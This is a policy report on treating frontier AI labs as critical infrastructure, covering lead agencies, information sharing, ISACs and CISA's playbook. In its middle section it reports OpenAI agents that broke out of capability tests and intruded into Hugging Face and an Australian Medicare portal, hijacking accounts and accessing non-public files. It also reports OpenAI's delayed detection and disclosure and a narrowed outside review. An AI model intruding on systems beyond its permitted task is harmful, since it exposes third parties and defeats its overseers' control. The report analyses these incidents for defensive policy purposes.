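CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents the exemption from public transparency laws as a key difference between ANCHOR-CI and the old council. That is wrong, or at least badly put, because CISA's explanation of the old arrangement and the 2022 charter both show that the old council was exempt from the same law on advisory committees.

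Information from closed meetings can still become public. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, applied to the old council's papers, though officials could withhold trade secrets, classified information and other exempt material. If a state official took part, that state's open-records law might also apply, and some states give infrastructure information little protection. The former CISA employee writes that under ANCHOR-CI, an exemption from the advisory committee law still does not block information requests.

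The old charter also barred participants from sharing what they learned with the press or the public without written permission, using it for their company's benefit, or pursuing government contracts through the council. HSToday reports that DHS left most such provisions out of the notice for ANCHOR-CI, including those on ethics, meeting procedures and record-keeping, and apparently expects to put them in later bylaws. Labs have particular reason to want these rules settled, because they compete fiercely, several sell to the government, and a description of one lab's defences would interest its rivals as well as foreign spies.

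The ANCHOR-CI charter does not protect companies from lawsuits by customers or shareholders over what they shared, nor does it exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. FDD writes that ANCHOR-CI preserves the old council's "legal protections", which could easily be misread as protection from such lawsuits. A company that wanted legal protection for a particular piece of information had to mark it and share it under whichever other law provided that protection.

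The energy industry described its loss in the same narrower terms. In a letter sent after the council ended, GPA Midstream (2025) and other trade associations told the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Energy how important the exemption from the advisory committee law was to them. The confusion probably arose because the liability protections were also at risk that year. FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) correctly treats these as two events: DHS dismantled the forum in March 2025, and Congress let the 2015 sharing law, which contains the liability protections, lapse that September. Congress has since revived that law only for short periods. A lab that joins an ANCHOR-CI council can hold discussions in private, but it needs the sharing law or another statute for protection from lawsuits.

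### CISA as lead agency

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead an AI sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote its report, told CyberScoop that AI will spread through finance, energy and government services, so the lead should be an agency that already coordinates across all of them. CISA also has experience running eight other sectors. Kolasky agreed that CISA is well placed, but he expects AI to bring its own coordination problems.

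CISA has started to claim part of the job. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave it several tasks, including expanding agencies' and infrastructure operators' access to AI-based defensive tools. Andersen divided AI security into protecting advanced models, using AI for defence, and helping organisations adopt it safely. He said CISA would have "a foot in every single one", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*.

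Whether CISA has enough staff is much less clear. The administration dismissed hundreds of CISA employees in 2025, and for 2026 it asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by nearly $500 million, to about $2.4 billion. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* that he was seeing fewer CISA staff and that those who remained were less involved.

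The cuts also reached CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division, which supported the old council, managed relations with industry, and would look after a new sector. A witness named Montgomery told a congressional hearing that without the division CISA could not set up information-sharing agreements or work with a sector, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA was working with DHS headquarters on a hiring initiative to rebuild its staff.

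CISA is an expert in defending networks but has less experience with how frontier models work. Members of Congress from both parties seem to recognize this gap. The Republican BRIDGE AI Act would have CISA bring in specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. A Democratic bill, described in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*, would create a team within CISA to identify gaps in its AI workforce, among other tasks.

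CISA's roles also conflict, because it is writing the incident-reporting rule under CIRCIA while asking companies to confide in it voluntarily. A lab might hesitate to discuss a weakness with an agency that may later ask why it didn't report an attack. The conflict is milder than at an ordinary regulator because CISA has little power to punish anyone, but it would grow if Congress let CISA enforce security standards on labs.

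### Commerce, Treasury and the Pentagon

The Commerce Department has the strongest claim to expertise, because the staff of CAISI, its model-testing office, already know the labs and their systems. But CAISI is far smaller than CISA. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. Labs work with CAISI voluntarily, and Commerce leads none of the 16 sectors, so it would have to build a sector partnership from scratch.

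Commerce also promotes American exports and controls the sale of advanced chips abroad. A department that wants American AI companies to win foreign customers might be slow to publicise a lab's security failures. But labs may speak more freely to an office of engineers than to an agency with ties to law enforcement.

The Treasury has been the lead agency for the financial services sector for years, and CyberScoop lists it with Commerce among the departments that have become more prominent in AI policy under Trump. The June order gave it work on defending against AI-enabled attacks. Its experience with banks would help it protect an industry of rich, competing companies. But it has no comparable expertise in model security, and it would be tempted to treat the labs mainly as suppliers to banks. The Treasury also chairs the committee that screens foreign investment in American companies, so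 it could be judging a lab's investors while asking the lab to share its secrets.

The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, knows most about the foreign intelligence services that might steal model weights. It already exchanges threat information with companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The Pentagon leads the defence industrial base sector and has far more money than any other candidate, although the NSA's own budget and staff numbers are classified. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also gives it a voice at the White House. He is vice chair of Trump's AI task force and has discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

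The Pentagon's other roles, however, conflict most with protecting the labs. It buys their models and uses them in military operations, so a lab that refused a military contract or restricted how soldiers used its model would depend on an unhappy customer for its protection. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, sometimes through software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about, so it may want to keep secret a flaw of this kind that a lab's model has just found. Foreign customers might also trust a lab less if its main contact in government were an intelligence agency.

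CISA is probably the best choice for the formal lead, provided it can hire enough people. It wouldn't need to be the best at everything, since CAISI could advise on models and the NSA could supply intelligence while CISA ran the meetings and kept the other sectors informed. Making the labs a sub-sector of information technology would produce roughly this arrangement without a new presidential fight over which agency leads. If CISA stays short of staff, the labs would do better to keep their direct contacts with CAISI and the NSA than to rely on a lead agency that can't respond to them.

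### Britain and the European Union

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Operators got a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre. The status covers the data centres but not the companies that develop the models inside them. If a lab kept its weights in a British data centre, the government would help protect the building and its power supply, but the designation would do little to stop a spy who stole an employee's password in San Francisco.

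The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which British ministers introduced in November 2025, goes somewhat further. It sets legal duties for larger data centres and for companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. A regulator might use that power on a lab if, say, hospitals came to depend on its model. This test would be more precise than asking whether the whole AI sector is vital, because the regulator would have to identify the service at risk.

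The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers medium-sized and large organisations in a list of important industries. The list includes cloud services and data centres but has no category for AI model developers. A lab that sells access to its models over the internet could still arguably count as a cloud service, because the directive defines cloud computing broadly, as remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. A lab that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own use probably would not.

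If a lab did count as a cloud provider, NIS2 would matter much more to it than the British designation. The lab would have to secure the systems it uses for its own operations as well as those that serve customers, and give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

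The EU covers model developers more directly in its AI Act. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. This duty depends on the model's capabilities, so a regulator can enforce it without first deciding whether the lab is critical infrastructure.

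## What security information labs and governments hold

Whichever agency takes the lead, it can pass on only what somebody tells it. Labs and governments each hold security information that the other needs, and it comes in five kinds:

- threats against the labs, such as intrusions, disloyal employees, theft of model weights, and distillation
- misuse of the labs' models by attackers
- flaws that the models find in other organisations' software
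- incidents caused by a lab's own AI agents, which are models that act on a computer with little supervision, for example by running programs or browsing websites
- results of tests for dangerous capabilities

| Kind | Who usually learns first | Who needs it | How fast | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats against labs | The lab, or an intelligence agency watching the attacker | Other labs, the FBI, intelligence agencies | Hours for a live intrusion, days or weeks for distillation | Attackers learn what gave them away, and an agency may lose a source |
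| Misuse of models | The lab that runs the model, or the victim | Targets, other labs, law enforcement | Hours | Attackers change their methods, and innocent users may lose privacy |
| Flaws in others' software | The lab | The software's maker, then its users | Days | Attackers can use the flaw before a fix exists |
| Incidents caused by agents | The lab, if it is watching closely, or the victim | The victim and its national cyber agency | Hours | Copycats can use the same weakness |
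| Dangerous-capability tests | The lab or government testers | Security agencies and defenders | Before the lab uses the model widely | Attackers learn which model to steal and what it is good for |

These are rough judgments, but they show why one channel with one set of rules would suit the five kinds of information badly. For example, a software maker needs the details of a flaw, but putting those details in a bulletin to hundreds of companies would be dangerous.

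### Threats against the labs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, catalogues 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights. It estimates which ones each type of attacker could manage, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and defines five levels of security for labs. The vectors fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Any bank would recognise some of these categories, such as running unauthorised code and misusing existing passwords.

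A follow-up RAND report covered the research ideas behind the models and listed 44 attack vectors. RAND's researchers judged these ideas harder to protect than weights because they aren't stored in one place. Copying a huge file may leave traces on a network, but an employee can simply remember an idea and take it to a rival. A lab might therefore first learn about a disloyal employee from the FBI.

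Both catalogues describe what attackers could do, but there is less public evidence of what they have done. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) argued that Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting American labs. He relied partly on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which warned that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre and said Chinese spies probably already had access to important intellectual property. He also cited the indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google. Of this evidence, only the indictment concerns a specific alleged theft, and Arnold gives no confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights.

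The public record may be thin partly because companies don't disclose breaches. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that, more than a year earlier, a hacker had broken into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the technology behind the company's models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of the story. The company reasoned that the forum contained no customer data. That is a sensible reason not to notify customers, but the FBI would still have wanted to know who was reading the forum.

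Labs have been more open about distillation. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China on their platforms, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on the subject on April 23, 2026. The office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns that used many proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Michael Kratsios, the office's director, warned that those copying the models could remove the original models' safety protections.

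Kratsios told agencies to share intelligence with American developers and help them strengthen their defences. His office also promised to promote wider sharing by developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The memorandum is a non-binding policy statement, and The Next Web reports that it came with no sanctions.

Information about distillation campaigns is a good candidate for sharing because no single party sees a whole campaign. A lab can see suspicious questions coming from certain accounts, but it may not know who controls those accounts. An intelligence agency may know which foreign company is behind the campaign without knowing which accounts it uses. A rival lab may be seeing the same pattern. A campaign can also run for weeks, so information that arrives after a few days is still useful.

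Others wanted the government to do more than share information. A think tank memo, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, called for specific ways to hold distillers accountable and for policy on their access to advanced chips. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would require assessments of these attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions would need stronger evidence than a warning does. A lab can block an account on suspicion, but the government should be much surer before it puts a foreign company on a public list.

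A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open-source models. The labs do compete with the companies they accuse, so agencies should check the labs' claims against government intelligence. This rivalry doesn't make the claims false, and labs look for distillation because they have a commercial interest in stopping it.

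### Misuse by attackers

A lab is well placed to notice misuse of its models because the attacker's instructions pass through its servers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report on the espionage campaign, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations worldwide and got into a small number of them. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published the report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the activity.

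That gap is less troubling because the victims could act on a private warning before a public report came out. Other labs also needed a quick warning, since a group that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones elsewhere. But a lab that passes on everything it finds suspicious will eventually share the conversations of innocent customers. Other labs can often work from a description of the attackers' methods, without users' names or the text of what they wrote.

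Labs can't see how people use models that run on their own computers. If an attacker uses a stolen model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download, the victim will probably be the first to discover the attack, but may not be able to tell which model the attacker used.

### What labs learn from their own models

Labs now find large numbers of software flaws, as Anthropic says it has done with Mythos Preview. The software's maker needs the details first because it can write the fix. On 6 July 2026, for example, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a vulnerability that OpenAI's agents had found in a JFrog product.

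A lab should also be the first to know when one of its agents breaks into someone else's system, since it runs the agent and keeps the records, though it may have far more records than anyone can read. A Reuters story in The Standard reports that in 2026 AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The victim needs to know quickly even if the agent did no damage, because a human attacker could use the same weakness.

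Test results give governments time to prepare before a new AI ability causes trouble. A security agency that knows a model can break into well-defended networks can warn hospitals and utilities before attackers get a similar model. The agency rarely needs the full transcript of a test, which attackers could use as instructions. An overall result and a description of the type of attack would usually be enough.

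Labs should report serious test results when they obtain them, whether or not they plan to release the model, because a lab may never release its most dangerous one. OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models involved in an attack by its agents in July 2026 was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. A government that asked for test results only before a public launch would not have received any for that model.

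### Sharing, reporting and response

In that attack, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began as a test of dangerous capabilities and involved newly discovered software flaws. A single event can thus produce several of the five kinds of information, and the lab has to decide what sort of message to send and to whom.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, separates three activities that people often confuse:

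- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange, usually voluntary, in which companies, researchers and officials tell each other what they know before anything goes wrong.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law or an agreement requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, often under great time pressure.

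The Forum, which runs a sharing arrangement among its members, argues that each activity should be designed separately. If telling an official about a near miss could trigger a legal duty to report, companies would share fewer near misses. A government that requires reports also needs people who can act on them.

The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they stand to benefit from its advice to define incidents narrowly and allow time for thorough analysis. Officials could reasonably prefer a short early warning that the company corrects later. But the Forum is right that the three activities are different, and confusion between them probably delayed the Australian government in the second of the two cases below.

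### Two incidents in 2026

| Step | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim learns of it | Detects it in the week of 13 July; OpenAI gets in touch about its role on 20 July | OpenAI sends an email on 10 September; staff notice it on 11 September |
| National authorities learn of it | By 16 July | 15 September |
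| Public learns of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

Dates in the Medicare column are in Australian time. The intrusion took place on 18 June UTC, and the Prime Minister announced it in New York on 23 September.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test but decided not to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI's August technical report acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to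 act on them.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity to the July attack. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out an outside review, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore didn't cover the weeks when OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the attack.

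A sharing channel with the government would have done little about this first delay. OpenAI already had the information, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance. Better monitoring and clearer rules for stopping a test would have helped more. Still, if OpenAI had recognised in May that its agents were using Hugging Face accounts, a private warning would have given Hugging Face several weeks to strengthen its defences.

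The second delay came after the attack. On 16 July Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data, and neither company made the connection. On 19 July OpenAI received another alert about its own systems. When the companies compared evidence on 20 July, they found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials and that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

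A sharing channel could have shortened this delay. If Hugging Face had sent the server's name to a service that all the labs monitored, OpenAI might have recognised it within hours. That could have saved up to four days after the public disclosure, depending on when Hugging Face found the name. It would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have sooner stopped the agents, which were still expanding their access to its own systems on 19 July. The conversation on 17 July shows that the companies needed to exchange threat indicators, the technical details that identify an attack, as well as know whom to call.

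The government could also have connected the hack to OpenAI's agent by asking the few companies capable of building such an agent whether they recognised the evidence. The FBI had been alerted before OpenAI realised its agent was responsible, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. The FBI declined to comment, so it isn't clear what it did with the information.

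Hugging Face also needed help analysing a log of more than 17,000 events as part of its response. It first tried frontier models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. Such arrangements are much more useful if they exist before an attack.

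In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed non-public files, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

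OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the intrusion. It had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. A sharing channel could have shortened that delay only if the Australians had noticed the intrusion themselves and asked the labs about it. The remedy is closer monitoring, so that a lab notices its agent's break-in when it happens.

OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. It may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, but an agreed contact and a practice of sending incomplete warnings could probably have prevented most of the delay. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

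OpenAI finally sent the email on 10 September, to an address where members of the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and after the weekend the agency's staff began checking whether it was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. They took the website offline that evening. For more than five days after OpenAI's warning, anyone else who found the same vulnerability could have used it.

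A clearer message, or one sent to the Signals Directorate or a round-the-clock contact at Services Australia, would have shortened this delay more surely than the others. The email was partly a tip about a flaw and partly a report that an intrusion had already happened, but the agency handled it mainly as a tip. Under the Forum's distinction, OpenAI should have reported an incident, and Services Australia should have begun its response at once while checking the technical details.

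The warning then moved slowly through the government. Services Australia rated the incident as "low" impact. The offices of the Prime Minister and several other ministers heard about it only on 19 September, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator. A direct line from OpenAI to the Signals Directorate would not necessarily have prevented the delay, because officials would still have had to decide whom else to tell.

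Closer contact might even have delayed publication, since a private channel can warn officials sooner but also give both sides a reason to keep the warning from everyone else. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose the breach "without mutual agreement". Staff in the minister's office worried that the company would announce it first. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, when outlets including SBS News (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026) reported the Prime Minister's announcement.

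## Sharing threat intelligence with and among the labs

OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to an inbox for the general public. Banks, utilities and other industries have spent about 25 years building better ways to share warnings about attacks, mostly through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The labs have had a small sharing arrangement of their own since 2025, and the Trump administration has promised a larger one.

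### How a warning passes through an ISAC

Suppose a frontier lab belongs to an ISAC, and its security staff notice a contractor's laptop sending files to an unfamiliar internet address at night. That address is a threat indicator. It could reach the other members like this:

1. The staff confirm that the address is malicious, for example by finding stolen passwords among the files, and note when the laptop contacted it.
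2. They take out whatever other companies don't need, such as the contractor's name, the names of internal servers and the contents of the files.
3. They mark the warning to show who may see it.
4. They send it to the ISAC by email, through a web portal or as a file that other companies' security software can read. The ISAC's analysts compare it with other reports and can remove the lab's name.
5. Other members block the address and search their old network records for it.

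Much of the benefit comes from searching those old records. If a second lab finds that its network contacted the same address three weeks earlier, it has discovered an intrusion it missed. It can then tell the ISAC how the attackers got in, which gives the first lab something new to look for.

ISACs generally mark shared information using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

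| Label | Who may see the information | What a lab might send under it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly | The name of a recruiter suspected of working for a foreign spy service |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A weakness in a login system that several labs use |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it | An attacker's address that cloud customers should block |
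| Green | The wider security community, but not the public | The pattern of questions in a distillation campaign |
| Clear | Anyone | Advice on a flaw after the software's maker has fixed it |

The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. A member that ignores them may lose its place in the ISAC, or at least the trust of the people who send the most useful warnings.

A single IP address soon stops being useful, because an attacker can rent a new one in minutes. Blocking it can also block innocent websites if it belongs to a cloud company that hosts them. A description of how the attackers work stays useful longer, but it takes an analyst more time to write and reveals more about the victim.

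### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. The Forum has piloted the arrangement with six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information on three subjects:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
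- threats of unauthorised access to models or tampering with them, including threat indicators and details of the attackers
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

An ordinary ISAC mostly covers attacks and vulnerabilities. The Forum's members can also warn each other about what their own models might do, which matters because one lab's discovery about its model often applies to its rivals' next models.

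Companies may use the information they receive only to make frontier AI safer or more secure. For example, they can improve how they detect attackers, design new tests for their models, or train a model on examples of a known attack so that the model learns to resist it. They may not use a rival's report on a model's hacking ability to build a better hacking product.

That rule must be hard to enforce, since an engineer who reads how a rival's model behaves can't forget it when she goes back to product work. A sensible lab would therefore describe the attack in detail and say as little as possible about its model.

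The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and reports concrete improvements in safety and security at its member companies. It gives no figures or examples, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies use the arrangement, or whether some receive information without sharing any.

The pilot's narrow membership is also a problem. In July 2026, the evidence connecting the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI was a server name that Hugging Face had. Hugging Face is not one of the six companies in the pilot, so even perfect sharing among them would not have given OpenAI that name. Elon Musk's frontier AI company, xAI, is also outside the pilot. The Forum wants to add more developers and is still exploring how to share with governments.

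### CISA's playbook

Labs can already share security information with the US government through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies that CISA announced in 2021. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how AI developers and their customers can use it to send the agency information about attacks and vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, still named the collaborative among the partnerships he was relying on, according to MeriTalk.

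A company can email the collaborative or fill in an encrypted web form. CISA's staff decide how urgent the message is, check it, remove details that would identify the sender, and add what they know from other sources. They may then warn other victims, tell companies how to detect the attack, or coordinate action against the attacker's servers. They can also pass the information to states and foreign governments if its marking allows.

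Much of the accompanying checklist would suit any cyberattack. CISA asks for internet addresses, times, the damage done and how confident the company is. It also asks for details specific to AI, such as the model's name and version, which outside systems the model could reach, and the prompt and response that show the attack worked.

The first question on the checklist is whether the information concerns an incident or a vulnerability. Asking this might have saved days in Australia, where Services Australia handled OpenAI's report of a break-in mainly as a tip about a vulnerability. CISA also asks companies to share "early and often", and accepts reports that leave some of the checklist blank.

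CISA's playbook doesn't cover AI safety, which CISA defines as risks to life, health, property or the environment. A lab that found its model was good at designing viruses would have to tell someone else, such as CAISI. If an agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's network, the incident is harder to classify, because it is both a safety failure at the lab and a cyberattack on the victim. CISA would presumably want to hear about the attack. But it wrote the playbook before the incidents of 2026, and a lab shouldn't have to work out which parts of an incident it may report.

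Everything in the playbook is voluntary. The 2015 sharing law protects only threat indicators and defensive measures, so some checklist answers could fall outside its protection.

### Where the official AI-ISAC stands

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration assigned the creation of an AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. On 3 February 2026, Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a memo on how to create the centre was still passing between agencies and that he knew of no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

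Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes a CISA official calling the plan a "pre-decisional memo" with several options. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to balance government and industry leadership. That balance matters because a lab may be more careful about what it sends to a centre that officials control. Companies usually run their own ISACs, but Nextgov describes the AI-ISAC as led by DHS.

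The AI-ISAC that the administration promised does not appear to have opened as of mid-November 2026. A separate, private body with the same name launched in October 2025.

Andersen also said in February that he hoped to get the AI-ISAC right so that the industry wouldn't later feel a need for "a separate, parallel group". By then the Forum's agreement was almost a year old and the private AI-ISAC had existed for about four months.

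The administration has meanwhile set up other bodies with related roles, including GOLD EAGLE, a joint project of the Treasury, DHS and the Pentagon that it announced in July. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes engineers from government and industry checking, ranking and fixing software flaws. GOLD EAGLE doesn't replace an ISAC, which would mainly pass on warnings about attackers and their methods.

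In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) noted that CISA was absent from the project in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' concern that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

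According to Reuters, the task force discussed national reporting standards on 12 November. Those standards could define what labs report but leave open who receives the reports.

CAISI is poorly equipped to help build a sharing centre. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an office with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. With CISA short of staff as well, the delay to the AI-ISAC is not very surprising.

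### Whether a new centre would duplicate the old ones

The IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for information technology companies, opposed the idea soon after the Action Plan came out. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes roughly this argument:

- AI is one tool among many that attackers use, and nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing or for malware.
- An ISAC is useful because its analysts look at all the threats to its members together and tell them which to deal with first.
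- Existing centres already discuss AI threats, and the IT-ISAC has dedicated forums for them.
- If the government has intelligence about AI threats, nothing stops it from sharing that intelligence through existing channels today.

The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for companies' time and money. But it is right about much of what the Action Plan had in mind. Whether a person or a model wrote a convincing fake email, the hospital that receives it needs to know the sender's address and the malicious link. The health sector's ISAC can provide both, so a second alert from an AI centre would mostly add to the staff's reading.

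The IT-ISAC's argument is weaker for the labs themselves because it addresses attackers who use AI, while labs also worry about attackers who want to take or manipulate their models. A distillation campaign may involve no malware or break-in. Most software companies would have no use for a description of one, but another lab could immediately search its own accounts for the same pattern.

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no company can defend against these threats alone. Sharing intelligence wouldn't require a new organisation, because the IT-ISAC could set up a closed group for frontier labs, with its own staff and rules on who sees what.

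The space industry has already done something similar. Visner (2026), who chairs the Space ISAC, told a House subcommittee that a group within the centre was working on threats to systems operating between the Earth and the Moon. The companies interested in that region did not have to start a separate ISAC.

A closed group would still need people who understand how labs train and run models. The Forum has those people, or can borrow them from its members, and it has already done the slow legal work of getting six rivals to sign an agreement. But it lacks regular links to government and to the companies that labs' models might harm. An AI-ISAC that supplied those links, and included cloud providers and companies such as Hugging Face, could be worth having. The case is much weaker for a centre that sent general AI warnings to all 16 sectors, because the existing ISACs can do that.

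### What the government can tell the labs

A new centre would also do little good unless the government had useful information to share through it. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a foreign spy service has told a recruiter to approach engineers at a particular lab, or that the service has set up a copy of the lab's login page.

A useful warning to a lab can expose the agency's source. If foreign spies discuss a fake login page and the lab blocks it the next day, the spies may guess that someone is reading their messages. The agency can avoid this by telling the lab only that a foreign state is interested in its staff, but that gives the lab no new information.

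Agencies can share some threat intelligence without revealing its source by using a tear line. An analyst writes the full report above the line, including how the agency knows, and a less classified version below it. The full report might describe an intercepted conversation, while the version below the line lists only a false address and advises the lab to block it. The lab can act on that advice, but it has to take the agency's word for the threat.

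CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests that when intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies could still teach labs what they have learned from running facilities at many levels of security. This would put no intelligence source at risk. Agencies could, for instance, show labs how to vet staff, keep phones out of certain rooms and stop one person from copying a secret file alone.

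This experience only partly applies to AI labs. A weapons laboratory can keep its most important files on computers with no internet connection, but an AI lab earns money by letting millions of strangers query its models. CSET makes the same point, and expects that even developing the option to protect some model weights from state hackers could take years. It wants the National Security Agency and CAISI to begin this work.

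CSET also proposes using the Frontier Model Forum as a contact point, so that agencies wouldn't need to call six companies separately. It considers an AI-ISAC a more ambitious version of this. Information would go in both directions, because labs see attacks that agencies don't. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have worked together to monitor attackers' activity.

Officials can sometimes let an AI lab benefit from a secret without revealing it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET wants CAISI and the national laboratories to continue similar tests for chemical and biological risks, using classified data. The testers can then tell the company that its model gives dangerous answers on some subject without revealing the correct answers.

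### Clearances and a proposed fusion centre

Some intelligence cannot be understood without its classified parts, which only people with security clearances may read. DHS already sponsors clearances for some employees of infrastructure companies. But labs employ many foreign researchers, and foreign citizens generally cannot get an American clearance.

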